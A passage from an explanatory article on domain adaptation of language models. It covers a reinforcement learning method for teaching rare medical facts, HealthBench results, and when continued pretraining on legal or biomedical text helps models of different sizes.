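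The adaptation used reinforcement learning alone, with no continued pretraining on medical text. Reinforcement learning by itself can't teach a fact the model never produces, so the researchers added an answer from another source, such as a stronger model, to the model's own answers. In the usual form of this method, the training signal for each token is proportional to the probability *p* that the model gives it, so an unfamiliar drug name with a probability of 0.001 gets about a thousandth of the signal it would get in fine-tuning. The new method removes the factor of *p* for unlikely tokens in good answers, and drops the outside answer once the model's own best answer scores at least as high.

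In a small test with an invented drug, the model never learnt the drug's name from reinforcement learning alone and hardly learnt it from the usual mixture, but learnt it quickly with the new method. With 20,000 training examples, the new method scored 67.2 on HealthBench, 2.7 points more than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

One invented name is little evidence that reinforcement learning could replace medical text as a source of thousands of facts. HealthBench also rewards careful and complete answers, which reinforcement learning teaches well. The result shows that a specialist model can give better medical answers than a frontier model, but it doesn't show that the specialist model knows more medicine.

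### When adaptation pays

The gains were clearest where the base model had probably seen little of the new text. Portuguese legal pages helped at every size, whereas English biomedical papers, which were largely in the base models' training data already, added a point or two after fine-tuning. This agrees with the results for RoBERTa in 2020 and with those of Öncel and colleagues. The new text should also resemble the text the model will be used on, since training on published papers helped so little with clinical notes.

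Adapting a small model makes most sense for an organisation that can't run a larger one. In Doll and colleagues' tests against the unadapted 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adaptation raised the 7-billion model's score from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means the judge had no preference. The training took 31 hours on eight H100 processors. The 3-billion model scored only 0.16 after adaptation. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gained about 12 times as much per unit of compute as the 7-billion one because its training used a twentieth of the compute, but its total gain in judged quality was smaller. Qwen3 8B ended slightly below its original version in judged quality, so even a recent model of a suitable size may gain nothing.

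The number of tokens needed also varies. Qwen3 8B made 90% of its gain in exam scores after 2.6 billion tokens, while Qwen3 0.6B took 6.3 billion and the Brazilian legal models needed still more. A developer with only a few hundred million tokens of domain text would have to repeat them many times, and might do better to add them during pretraining if possible. Doll and colleagues suggest letting the model look up exact facts, such as doses, in curated medical sources, since continued pretraining alone is unlikely to be the most effective way to make its answers precise.
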